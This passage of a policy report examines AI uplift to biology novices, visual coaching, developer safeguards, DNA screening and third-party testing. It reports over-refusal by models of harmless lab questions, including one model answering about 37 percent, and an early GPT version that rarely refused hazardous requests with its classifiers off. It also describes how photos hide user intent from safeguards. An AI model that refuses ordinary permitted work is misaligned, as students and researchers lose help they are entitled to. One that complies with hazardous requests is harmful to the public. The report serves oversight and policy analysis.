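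OpenAI thinks that two of the tests, on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between new models. Astra fell short on the published protocols, where it had to explain in its own words what went wrong. The evidence for the High rating is strong on written knowledge, but the tests don't involve novices.

#### Photographs, video and voice

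Of the four tests, only the virology test includes images, which are still pictures that experts chose to accompany their own questions. None uses video or speech. OpenAI separately tests whether Astra responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images, and Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That test measures whether a model declines harmful requests, not whether it can guide someone through physical lab work.

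OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, which it also rated High for biology and chemistry. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that scores on the tests for the High level fell slightly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three additions to OpenAI's biology tests. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it develops new computational methods. In the third, it carries out part of a laboratory workflow in simulation, using harmless organisms. The simulation is relevant to the possibility that robots will do the bench work, but none of the additions measures how well a model can coach a person.

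Anthropic included a virology test with images when it assessed Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's later decisions depend more on expert judgement. For Claude Mythos 5.1, most of the evidence that the model had not reached CB-2 came from exercises in which people tried to get useful help from it and found its strategic judgement and technical guidance inadequate. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons was limited, but it was uncertain.

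Google's published material is less informative. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes a search for situations in which Google's models could plausibly provide meaningful uplift, but it covers a model that Google has since replaced. No developer appears to have published a biological risk test in which a model coaches a novice through live video or voice.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

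In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a virology task as those with only the internet. The institute checked the protocols' feasibility in a laboratory.

Writing a protocol is a different task from carrying it out, so this result belongs with the studies of on-screen tasks. It is close to the 4.16-fold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report for novices using models. Both results suggest that models help novices a great deal with written work.

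The institute's bench studies address coaching more directly, but the institute hasn't published the number of participants or the results of a control group. The studies therefore can't narrow the wide range of possible effects left by the trial of 153 novices.

The institute's troubleshooting questions included images, and by mid-2025 models were answering them better than experts. But the institute has not reported whether the novices working in the laboratory could send photographs to a model. Its findings therefore suggest that models can interpret pictures of laboratory problems, but do not show whether this helps novices in practice.

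### What a camera changes for safeguards

A typed question often reveals the user's purpose, because someone who asks for help with a dangerous organism usually has to name it or describe it well enough for the model to recognise. But a photograph of a rack of tubes may show only clear liquid. A student, a hospital technician and a person with harmful intentions all hold a pipette the same way, so a picture of routine work gives little evidence of why someone is doing it.

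Safeguards for images need to draw on context, such as the earlier conversation or the organisation behind the account. This approach fits OpenAI's expectation that someone would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps to cause severe harm. OpenAI is therefore less concerned about any single answer. Because coaching is repeated and tailored, it gives a system more to assess than a single photograph would.

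Safety checks on live video also have to be fast. A system can delay a written answer for a few seconds while it checks the content, and the user will barely notice. But if it delays a warning about an air bubble that long, a student may already have emptied the pipette. Checking a longer stretch of video gives the system more context but delays the advice, which makes it less useful.

Video multiplies the chances of a false alarm too. Suppose that a system checks one frame per second and wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000. A ten-minute session has 600 frames, so if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

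1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

If errors on different frames were independent, almost half of all harmless sessions would set off an alarm. The real share would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so errors would tend to cluster. Even so, an error rate that is tolerable for single questions could make a live coach very annoying to use.

### Published safeguards

Developers describe three main kinds of safeguard besides training the model itself to refuse.

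**Classifiers** are programs that sort content into categories. An input classifier checks what the user sends, and an output classifier checks the model's reply. In OpenAI's two-stage system, a fast classifier picks out messages about biology or another sensitive subject, and a slower model then reads them and blocks replies that break the rules. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns inside the model as it generates a reply. If these suggest harmful content, the system pauses the reply for a separate check.

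An example with invented numbers shows why a second stage is useful. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 95 percent of harmful conversations and 1 percent of the rest, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. Blocking every flagged conversation would penalise many innocent people. A slower check can clear most of the false alarms, and it is practical because it runs only on the 1 percent of conversations that the classifier flagged.

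**Account-level monitoring** looks for patterns across a user's activity. OpenAI sends accounts that reach certain risk levels to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a person. It may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter limits, invite the user to apply for verified access or close the account. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. These were trained people, so the case isn't evidence about uplift to novices, but it shows that companies do act on what they find.

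**Verified access** lets approved users get help that the public version doesn't give. To use GPT-Rosalind-6, an organisation has to show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model and proper control over who can use it. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs an experiment. One advantage of verification for visual coaching is that it provides information about the user's purpose, which a photograph can't show.

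### The cost to students and scientists

Restrictions on laboratory help mostly affect people who want it for ordinary reasons. OpenAI says its extra limits cover help that would make dual-use laboratory work easier, including troubleshooting for some virology experiments. Vaccine researchers need the same kind of troubleshooting.

Tests of the last two major versions before GPT-6.2 show the trade-off. SecureBio ran its own test, BioTIER, which contains requests a model should refuse and harmless ones it should answer.

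| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: dual-use requests handled safely | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI: harmless requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: hazardous requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests answered | 99.0% | 95.3% |

Astra was safer on every measure of risk but less helpful on both measures of harmless use. In SecureBio's test, the share of harmless requests that went unanswered rose from 1 percent to 4.7 percent. That share is still small, and the gain in safety was larger. But chemistry teachers outnumber weapons programmes, so even a small increase in refusals could affect many more legitimate users than dangerous ones.

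Other models have refused harmless prompts far more often. SecureBio (2026), in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, followed models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. One Anthropic model answered only about 37 percent of the harmless prompts at first, then about 57 percent in early November. Some of these prompts were deliberately close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, so the results overstate how often a typical student would be refused. Because refusal rates can change this much within a month, a score published at launch may soon be out of date.

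Verified access can reduce the burden, though not equally for everyone. A university laboratory can apply as an institution, but a hobbyist or a student working at home has no institution to vouch for them and may have the least access to a human teacher.

Much of the useful help from visual coaching is about general technique, such as how to hold a pipette. Blocking this help would disrupt ordinary coursework for an uncertain gain in security. It seems more sensible to restrict help by subject and context, and to rely on other controls for what those restrictions can't cover.

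### Controls on materials

Some controls, mainly DNA synthesis screening, work the same way whether a person learned a technique from a model, a video or a professor. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with sequences of concern and check who the customer is. They don't have to interpret a user's photographs or guess the purpose of a conversation.

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, argue that governments should invest in physical checks, including mandatory DNA screening. They also recommend oversight of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. In their view, AI can strengthen screening by recognising new designs that current systems miss. Their main concern is AI that writes software and designs biological sequences, but the argument applies at least as well to coaching, since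 bench work needs materials whatever advice the worker receives.

Screening synthetic DNA orders also burdens ordinary users less. A student diluting food colouring does not order synthetic DNA, and legitimate researchers who order it can usually explain why. The burden falls on suppliers and on research with unusual sequences.

A 2024 US framework required institutions that received federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. The US government has now imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Biosecurity experts gave the policy "tempered praise". Its effect will depend on which suppliers and customers it covers and how the government enforces it.

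RAND researchers treat screening as one part of a larger strategy. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists the layers they propose: restricted access to AI, screening of precursors, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Steph Guerra, who led the work, presents the strategy in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) as a way to reduce the danger while preserving legitimate research. The case for several layers is stronger because nobody knows how much coaching helps, and controls on materials are worth having whether its effect is large or negligible.

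### How far outsiders can check the assessments

Outside testing has improved for OpenAI's models. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered early findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It found mixed changes in ability and no clear leap. In one hazardous test, an early version with the system-level classifiers switched off seldom refused the requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio's access therefore led to a change before release, which would not have been possible if it had only reviewed the finished system card.

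Outside testing can also confirm a developer's own scores. SecureBio gave GPT-6 Astra 57.8 percent on the virology test, close to OpenAI's 55.8 percent. The gap may arise because SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the total. On another SecureBio test, OpenAI later corrected Astra's published score from 61.6 to 59.2 percent because Astra, unlike the comparison models, had been able to search the web.

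Anthropic has been less open about chemical and biological risk, at least for one model. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, based on the public evidence, that the model probably had not reached CB-2. But the reviewers estimate that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few, different experts might have reached a different verdict. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to check its conclusion, although it had done so for other risks.

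Standards have varied even more between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted more than ten reported biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1. Both companies have since released newer models.

Some secrecy is reasonable. OpenAI shares its detailed threat scenarios only with selected outsiders, because the details could help an attacker. It also keeps some test questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training. But this means independent scientists can't rerun those tests or judge the quality of the questions.

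Government institutes could fill part of this gap, since they can examine confidential material without publishing it. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. If the companies provide the full amount, two-thirds of the money will come from developers whose models the lab may study. This funding wouldn't necessarily bias the lab's work, but the lab would be more credible if it could choose its own questions and publish results its funders dislike. A good first study would be a controlled test of live visual coaching on harmless tasks.
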